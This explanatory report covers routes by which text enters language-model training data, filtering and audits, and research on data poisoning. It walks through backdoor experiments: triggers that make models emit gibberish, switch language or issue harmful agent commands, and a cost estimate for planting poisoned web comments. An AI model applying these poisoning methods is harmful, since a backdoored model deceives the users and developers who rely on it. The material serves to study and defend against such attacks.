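# Controls on who can contribute to AI training data: automated collection, restricted contributors and human review

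## How training data is collected and who can add to it

A language model learns from training data, which is the text, code, images and human ratings its developer gathers. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its output fits these examples better. Anyone who can add to the data can therefore affect the model, usually very slightly but occasionally much more. Most people who contribute don't know they are doing so, for example when they write a blog post, correct a date on Wikipedia or press a thumbs-down button. Some contributors are paid. Others might deliberately add or alter examples to change what the model learns, which researchers call data poisoning.

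### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text, mostly from the web, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 23.8 trillion tokens for the AI company Reflection's Beam model, but only 13.7 trillion of those are distinct, because the company used some material more than once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.9 trillion for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the data along with the model, so outsiders can trace a document through the whole process, which few models allow. Between pretraining and the later stages, Olmo 3 also had a "midtraining" stage that used 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully.

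Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, typically a request paired with a good answer, to shape how the model behaves. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 examples in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets. Preference data are judgements of which of several answers is better, and training on them makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. The matching Olmo 3 preference set has 259,922 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected conversation. People made these judgements when the method was new, but developers now often have another model make them.

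*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total training data used for Olmo 3 after the base model at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining. So a single fine-tuning example makes up a much larger share of the fine-tuning data (one in about two million) than a single document does of the pretraining data (one in nearly four billion).

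### Six routes from author to model

European Union rules require makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* divides the sources in that summary into public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. For questions of control, it helps to also group the material by who writes it and who sees it before use.

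A post on a hobby website can enter training data through Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web using a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) and gives the copies away. Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 of these crawls, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Software stripped out the page layout, then removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then anything too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing copies and near-copies reduced this to 9.7 billion, and a classifier (a small program that has learned to sort text) graded each remaining document for quality. About 3.15 billion of the Common Crawl documents, roughly one in eighty of the original total including duplicates, went into the final mix, where they supply 76.1% of the tokens.

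No one read this data as it was collected and filtered. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call hand-checking infeasible at this scale. At ten seconds a document, one person reading nonstop would need about a thousand years to get through just the documents left after filtering. People check the filtering rules instead. For Beam, Reflection sampled a few thousand documents per subject area, inspected what each promising rule would remove and keep, and then ran the chosen rules over the full collection.

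People other than a site's owner can add text to some web pages, for example by commenting. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, about 23% had forms that accept a comment without an account. Advertisers can add almost nothing to the crawl because their ads load through scripts that run in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than a million advertising slots they examined in the crawl.

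Text from volunteer sites such as Wikipedia reaches the model differently, through a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole site made at one time and then distributed. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and other volunteers check the edits after they go live. Carlini and colleagues cite an average of a few minutes before someone reverts vandalism, but a snapshot that copies the page during those minutes keeps the vandalized version permanently. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, used a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, which lacks any corrections made after that date. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of that model's pretraining tokens, while code from GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish, makes up 6.9%.

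Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing copies of the content, and each user downloads the content from those addresses. LAION-5B, for example, is a set of five billion image addresses with captions. The contributor of each image is whoever controls its address on the day of the download, and that person may have no connection to whoever first posted the picture.

Paid annotators write answers, label text and compare outputs. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listing "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its data sources for Claude 4. Unlike with the open web, an employer can choose who these people are and read their work before adding it to the training data. Employers may not read the work, though, because reading everything also costs money.

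In a volunteer dataset, unpaid people write or share examples and the organisers publish the result. These datasets can also influence what goes into much larger ones. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the classifier that graded their web pages, their examples of good text included ELI5, which contains questions and answers from a Reddit forum, and WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot. Text written by members of the public therefore affected which of 9.7 billion web documents were included.

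Developers also reuse collections that others have published. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another recent model, come from Nemotron, which the chip company Nvidia released. The scientific papers from arXiv in Olmo 3 come from the dataset Proof-Pile-2, which took them from an earlier dataset, RedPajama. Each new user either repeats the earlier checks or trusts them. Even crude checks can find problems. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* discarded every example with a missing message field or an empty turn before training on the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, which removed almost 10% of the set.

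Users of a finished model also contribute training data. In its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists material from people who press the thumbs or feedback buttons or otherwise choose to share their data. Anthropic's general notice on training also includes conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. Anyone who can use the product can press the feedback buttons. A reviewer can read a conversation, but a thumbs-down on its own gives a reviewer very little to check.

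The last route is text generated by other models, usually called synthetic data. Anthropic lists it among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, sources labeled synthetic account for about 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Outside contributors still supply some of this material indirectly. Of those synthetic tokens, 5.9 billion are question-and-answer cards that a model made from Reddit posts, and another 3 billion derive from Wikipedia.

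Paraphrasing web pages with a model removes nearly all odd-looking planted text but mostly leaves fluent falsehoods in place. Graf and colleagues inserted planted text into web pages and had a model paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company's product was better than a rival's survived in 65.3%. This is about what one would expect when a model is told to keep the meaning.

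### Kinds of contamination

Contamination is anything in a training set that its makers would have excluded had they recognised it. That covers several quite different problems.

Planted material comes from data poisoning. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and much of what researchers know about poisoning comes from experiments. Careless or fraudulent work is more mundane, such as an annotator clicking at random to finish a batch or inventing answers. The difference in motive matters technically because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, large models tolerate a lot of random error, while tiny amounts of deliberately chosen error can produce specific mistakes.

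An annotator may also submit a chatbot's reply as their own work. Even if the reply is good, the record of where it came from and who made it (its provenance) is wrong, so the developer believes it has bought human judgement when it has bought more model output. Synthetic data that is labelled as such doesn't have this problem.

Illegal and harmful content gets into training data without anyone intending to affect a model. Carlini and colleagues quote an earlier audit of LAION-400M, a smaller dataset related to LAION-5B, which found pornography, images of rape and ethnic slurs. Ettinger and colleagues removed 4.9% of their academic PDF pool because of private information. They had to identify each document's type, since a name and employer that are harmless on a conference paper can be sensitive on a bank statement. Test questions also leak into training data, which lets a model score well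 on questions it was trained on.

A check built for one of these can barely detect another. In tests by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2%, a difference the team did not consider significant. Those filters measure whether a page is decent English prose, so a well-written lie can pass them.

### What a control can decide

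Some controls determine which sources a developer uses at all, such as a blocklist of spam sites or a decision to buy text from a publisher. Others limit who may submit. A website that requires an account to comment restricts who can contribute, and a company that hires annotators by name restricts this much further. Developers also use filters and human reviewers to decide what to accept from the remaining contributors, judging each item rather than the person who submitted it.

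Stored training data can also be changed after it has been checked. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 family, describes models trained on a sealed release of 806 files with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. If somebody compares the codes, they can detect later changes to a file. But a hash doesn't check the quality of the data, so the codes will still match if a file was already poisoned when the release was sealed.

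### Three measures

Recall is the share of all bad items that a filter or reviewer catches. The false rejection rate is the share of all good items that the filter or reviewer wrongly removes. The two measures have different denominators, which causes a lot of confusion.

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive and 20 of them are bad. A reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
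|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Rejecting 90% of the bad items and 5% of the good ones cuts the bad share from 2% to about 0.2%. But nearly three quarters of the rejected items are good, because there were far more good items to begin with. If the 49 people whose good items were rejected are volunteers, some may not contribute again.

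Real filters can do much better on an easy target. Reflection built a detector for scanned pages where the text-recognition software had repeated itself, and reports a recall of 92.0% with only 0.06% of clean pages wrongly flagged. On the 1,000 submissions above, that would catch 18 bad items and probably reject no good ones. These pages are an easy target, however, because nobody is trying to make them look normal. Measuring recall also requires a test set whose bad items are already known. Reflection made one by oversampling risky pages and then adjusting its calculations for the oversampling. Nobody has such a list for poison on the live web, so researchers plant their own examples and count how many get through.

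Inclusion probability is the chance that an item placed at a source ends up in the final training set. In the example it is 2 in 20, or 10%, for a bad submission. On the web the item has to pass several stages, and Graf and colleagues multiply the chances together:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The paper's measurements give 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%, though its introduction gives 0.15%. This is the chance for a randomly chosen crawled page, and most crawled pages have no comment section. For a comment already on a page, only the last two factors apply, so the chance is about 4%. Counting only the 23% of comment systems that need no account lowers the overall figure to about 0.03%, if pages with those systems survive at the same rate as the rest.

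These numbers are low, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input) in an experiment the team cites. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents in would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could achieve. The estimate is based on one developer's filters, used for Olmo 3, and on simulated comments, because the team did not want to post poison on other people's websites. Saved copies of pages also don't show a site's defences against spam bots, so the true chance of getting a comment posted could be much lower.

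## How much bad data it takes to change a model

How well a filter, reviewer or entry rule must work depends on how much bad data it takes to change a model. Suppose a filter removes 99% of planted documents. If the attacker needs one in every thousand documents in the dataset, the filter makes an already enormous job a hundred times bigger. If 250 documents are enough however large the dataset is, the attacker can make up for the filter by planting 25,000.

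### From a percentage to a count

Researchers used to describe the amount of bad data needed to change a model as a percentage of its training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated attacker control of 0.1% of the pretraining data and created backdoors with several effects. If an attacker needs 0.1%, large models are fairly safe because that is a lot of data. For Olmo 3, it is 5.9 billion tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each, and the number would keep rising as datasets grew. But Zhang and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of data, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. Their experiment therefore couldn't show whether the percentage or the number of documents mattered.

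Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 planted documents, three times each to allow for chance, for a total of 72 models.

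Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the team chose this behaviour partly because it can be measured straight after pretraining, while many other backdoors only show up reliably after fine-tuning.

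The team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely ones. The team counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text was noticeably worse.

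The attack failed at every model size with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. A higher percentage of poisoned data did not make the attack stronger. The smallest model's data had about 22 times the concentration of poison of the largest's, but its perplexity rose by only about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger models.

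The team didn't test any totals between 100 and 250 planted documents, so the exact minimum is unknown. During training, the backdoor began to appear in the 7-billion and 13-billion models after about 100 to 125 planted documents, while the smallest model needed 150 to 250. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have been only slightly below the minimum.

A second set of experiments tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German when the trigger appeared. To save money, the team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a saved point halfway through. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the runs reached similar success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. The team suspects that a model needs a certain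 number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but hasn't tested this directly.

### Fine-tuning needs even fewer examples

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the amount of harmless data mixed in from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted an equation to the results:

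success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The team warns that other equations could fit the same data points, so these figures are only a guide.

The team got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to switch to German in response to a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate (how far each example moves the model) mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number barely depends on dataset size, though it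 can still vary a lot with how the developer trains the model.

Ninety examples are few enough for one paid contractor to write. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. But they say there is much less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant text on the web.

### What later training removes

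Clean training can weaken a backdoor. When the team continued Pythia's pretraining for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data alone, the German-switching behaviour faded slowly. The speed depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but the team had only three cases to compare and didn't claim a rule. In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

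Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. About 100 examples of German questions answered in English brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because someone who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples to counter it.

### How far the 250 figure goes

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from a narrow setting. Gibberish and an unexpected change of language are simple, low-stakes behaviours, and Anthropic says earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or to get around safety training. The study's largest dataset, at 260 billion tokens, is also about one twenty-third the size of Olmo 3's, so nobody knows whether the count stays constant at the scale of today's leading models. The team also put the poisoned documents straight into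 the training data, but a developer's filters might well have removed those that were mostly random tokens.

The pretraining result also describes models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour through the whole training process: a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a harmful command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue commands on a user's computer.

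The attack often worked when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. When the trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request anyway, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

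Hu and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison, using the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the largest model still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. The exact value doesn't mean much, because it comes from a single training run and a run with twenty times as much poison scored only 0.8%. But 2,500 of these shorter documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. About the same amount of text therefore had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was harder and had to survive fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of data, so their results don't test the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

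The effect of model size is also uncertain. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the ordinary-text trigger, success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted comments favouring one company or product over another. In their 65-million-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the preference for the promoted name from 55.3% to 73.9%, and about 40% of the poisoning effect remained after fine-tuning. Less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that a preference affects ordinary answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can correct it, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of poison side by side.

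A model can also be taught false facts without a trigger. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. In a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, that small percentage would still be about 59 million tokens, or 140 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

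### Making a model worse in general

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, and for this the percentage does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

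Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. There is a simple argument that a should be 2. A small share of poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model's parameters are at a minimum of the error, where small moves have little effect, so the error rises only in proportion to ε². Halving the poisoned share would then cut the added error to a quarter.

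But the fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. In one version of it, the exponent is always below 1. At an exponent of two thirds, a filter that removed 99% of the poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 22 rather than 100. It is still a hypothesis that real language models behave this way. Either way, adding clean data dilutes this kind of damage, but it doesn't appear to dilute the effect of a simple backdoor.

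### What this asks of a control

Suppose an attacker needs n items in the final training set, and each item placed at a source has an inclusion probability of p. If the attacker places m items, then on average m × p of them get in. Setting this equal to n gives:

m = n / p

The table uses 250 documents for a simple backdoor and 500,000 for the 0.1% of data in Hu and colleagues' main experiment.

| Planted items stopped | Inclusion probability | Items to place if 250 must arrive | Items to place if 500,000 must arrive |
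|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 250 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 2,500 | 5 million |
| 99% | 1% | 25,000 | 50 million |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 250,000 | 500 million |

A control that stops 99% of planted items therefore makes the attack a hundred times more expensive without making it impossible. How much protection this gives depends on the price of each attempt. If a program can post a comment for a tenth of a cent, 25,000 attempts cost $25. If each attempt requires getting a new person through an identity check, at $100 per person, the same number costs $2.5 million. A modest filter on a source that is expensive to enter can therefore protect better than an excellent filter on a source open to anyone. Graf and colleagues measured an inclusion probability of about 0.13% for comments on the open web, where attempts are cheap.

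The formula gives an average. With 25,000 attempts at 1%, the number that get in will typically be within about 16 of 250, so an attacker who wanted to be fairly sure of reaching 250 would place around 28,000. A bigger problem is that the formula treats attempts as independent. A filter applies the same rules to every document, so similar documents tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who finds a style of text that passes has an inclusion probability near 100% for that style, however well the filter did on its test set. However, software that removes near-copies may delete most of a batch written in one style.

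Two filters that each stop 90% of planted items will together stop 99% if their errors are independent. But if both tend to miss the same well-written lies, the second filter catches almost nothing that the first one missed.

By the same formula, keeping the average number of items that get in below n out of m requires an inclusion probability below n / m. Suppose an attacker can make a million posts and the developer wants fewer than 100 to get in, because 100 was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. The controls then have to stop more than 99.99% of the posts. Showing that any filter does this would be very hard, because the test set would need tens of thousands of planted items for even a few expected misses.

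Anthropic argues that the 250 result is less useful to attackers than it looks, because their main difficulty has always been getting data they control into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. The company also thinks defenders have some advantage, since the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This advantage only exists if the developer carries out those inspections, and Hu and colleagues' benchmark scores show that an ordinary capability test isn't enough.

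### Who is known to be trying

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, openly aims to poison AI training data by tricking AI companies' crawlers into collecting corrupted material. Futurism, citing an interview in The Register, reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies. It says the poisoning could do serious damage "if pulled off at a large enough scale". The project aims to do general damage, so the finding about 250 documents is of limited help to it. According to Halder and colleagues' results, it would need to poison a meaningful share of the whole dataset.

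The project is part of a wider protest movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group on the subject, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and clean their data, so poisoning a commercial model is much harder than planting a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia.

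The evidence that such groups have succeeded mostly concerns chatbots that search the web. AdNews reports that the groups once got the AI search summary of DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, with himself at the top. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. This speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a live search, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers don't retrain models overnight. A search engine can drop a false page the next day, but a model that had learned the claim in pretraining would keep it until further training removed it.

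The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, works on a much larger scale. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. If these were as long as Souly and colleagues' documents, one year's output would be about 0.1% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Much of the material is copies and translations, so deduplication and language filters would probably remove a large part of it.

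In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Seven of the ten cited the network's own articles, so live search explains at least some of the repetition. To find out whether the network has affected the models themselves, a researcher would need to ask the same questions with web search turned off and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the network's pages.

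## Automated collection compared with hand-picked sources

Developers can first keep bad data out when they choose where to collect training data. An open crawl takes pages from anyone with a website, and software sorts them afterwards. Collecting only from a list of approved sources excludes most of those people, and having staff write or choose every example excludes nearly all of them. More careful selection also costs more per word, so developers tend to rely on the crawl for pretraining and select more carefully for the smaller datasets they use later.

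### Why nobody reads a pretraining set

The largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 13 million hours, or about 6,500 years for someone who read for 2,000 hours a year.

One person can read a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, each 300 words long, in 200 hours, or five working weeks. Some sets are now much larger. The Olmo 3 set with 2.15 million examples would take one person more than 20 years to read if its examples were the same length, though a company could finish in about a year by splitting the work among 20 people.

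A model can read the documents instead. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, calculated the price for the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages in more than a thousand languages. Having a model classify a 400-character snippet from each of the 26.5 million documents would cost $90,456, or $12,309 if the developer paid only the basic price per token. At the lower rate, classifying snippets from Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would cost about $4.5 million. A large AI company could pay that, but 400 characters is about a seventh of an average document in the Slovak collection. The documents planted by Souly and colleagues opened with ordinary text, so a snippet from the top of one could look normal.

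### Training a classifier on good examples

The usual compromise is to judge a small set of documents carefully and have a program extend those judgements to the rest. The developer first gathers examples of good text, using either human judgement or an existing sign of approval, such as votes on a forum. The developer then trains a classifier to distinguish these examples from a random sample of the crawl, uses it to score every document in the crawl, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

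OpenAI used this method for GPT-3 in 2020. Its good examples were Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared an imitation of that mix with other sets of good examples. They started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and kept the model and training method fixed, so any difference in the models' scores should come from the data. Each classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages, and the team kept the top-scoring 10% of the crawl.

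| Good examples | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-3-style mix | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The average is scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25.

OpenHermes 2.5 is a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and the ELI5 examples were posts that Reddit users had scored highly. The team did not have to choose examples one by one for either set. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of only limited use for finding the text that trains models to the best benchmark scores.

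The classifier measures how closely a page resembles the good examples, so it can exclude good text of other kinds. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines the mistakes of a classifier trained on the same good examples and suggests that it may have learned to treat news articles as low quality. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, so a news report would look unlike them. A planted page written in the style of a helpful explanation would presumably score well.

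More recent filters often rely on a model's judgements. For FineWeb-Edu, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The team trained a small classifier to predict those grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens, of which 1.3 trillion passed. This took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, which at an assumed $2.50 an hour costs $15,000, or a tenth of a cent per million tokens. But the team tested the classifier against more of Llama 3's own grades, so the test measures how well it copied Llama 3, not how often either model was right.

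Other teams have since adapted the method to smaller languages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a model to score 500,000 German pages, and *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) built a Hindi collection of 90 billion tokens with similar classifiers. For *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), people labelled just 50 Romanian texts. The team added 50 translated English texts that already had scores and used all 100 to choose the model that would grade the rest.

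Because so few examples determine what happens to billions of pages, a mistake or a deliberate change in them could matter far more than one in the crawl. The examples are also much easier to check, since one person could read the 50 Romanian texts in an afternoon.

### What audits found in crawled text

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check five large multilingual datasets. The volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora (a corpus here is one language's part of a dataset) and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In translated pairs, they also marked wrong translations. The samples from 15 corpora contained no usable text, and those from 87 were less than half usable. In mC4, a dataset of Common Crawl text in 101 languages, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much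 of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

Averages across the whole dataset had hidden these problems. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 72% of mC4 lines were correct when they counted each language equally, but 93% were correct when they weighted languages by size, because the text in the biggest languages was nearly perfect. A random sample of the whole dataset would have come mostly from those languages.

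The problems were easy to spot once someone looked at the small languages separately. In one of the datasets, CCAligned, people who didn't speak a language well agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Checking 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours, depending on how much research the language required.

Repairing the corpora was harder. The team ran an improved language detector over the CCAligned corpora in which less than half the lines were correct. The median share of correct lines rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but the detector also removed more than three quarters of the good lines. The Lingala and Oromo corpora shrank from 22,000 sentences to 3,000 and 1,000, probably too few to be useful. Wrongly rejecting so many good lines may leave almost no text in a small language, even if the same rate would be tolerable in English.

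Old datasets remain in use with their faults. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4 and could confirm only 42.2% of the documents as genuine Yiddish from known sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet.

FineWeb2 is a newer dataset with more careful filters, and its Slovak text looks much better in a random sample, where a native speaker judged only two of 25 documents defective. But Šuppa and colleagues found that 5.32% of the Slovak documents came from a content farm, a mass of low-value, machine-generated pages spread over 2,851 addresses on Google's Firebase hosting service. These documents are unusually long, so they make up 12.3% of the words in the Slovak text. The speaker judged about three quarters of a small sample of the farm's documents defective,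 and most of the farm would have passed even stricter filter settings.

The farm was nearly absent before 2022 and made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in a crawl from early 2023. Developers want recent crawls for their recent information, but these crawls can also contain new kinds of spam that no one has written a rule against yet.

A simple audit could have found this farm. Someone who read 100 random Slovak documents would have had a 99.6% chance of seeing at least one of its pages. Šuppa and colleagues gave a model search tools to investigate the collection, and it found the farm in every run, at less than $3 a run. But the same model also found it by reading 300 documents that the researchers had picked at random. The FineWeb2 team couldn't test each language and had asked users to review the languages they cared about.

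### Illegal images in LAION-5B

A sample of 100 is too small to reliably find something extremely rare. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the LAION-5B image dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He reported 1,008 working links to known or likely abuse images among 5.8 billion entries, or about one in 5.8 million. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, had filtered it for such material before release, and withdrew it after the report. By then the dataset had been a source for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

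LAION cleaned the dataset by checking it against hashes of known abuse images and web addresses (LAION, 2024). Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied several thousand more. LAION had computed a hash for every image in 2023 to defend against data poisoning, so it could compare hashes without opening any images. It removed 2,236 matching links and released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

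LAION says that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead, and calls the number an upper limit for material known to its partners. That limit doesn't cover images that nobody had reported. An exact hash also misses a known image if somebody has resized it or saved it in another format. In addition to the matches, LAION removed about 65 million entries that an image classifier had rated as very likely unsafe and that also had suspicious words in their text. It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for this material and that developers should also use lists from expert organisations.

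No such list exists for ordinary private photographs. Human Rights Watch (2024) found pictures of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, and LAION removed links that the group had reported. A cleaned release also can't alter models already trained or copies already downloaded. LAION asked people with the old version to delete it or to remove everything missing from the new one.

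### What approved sources can supply

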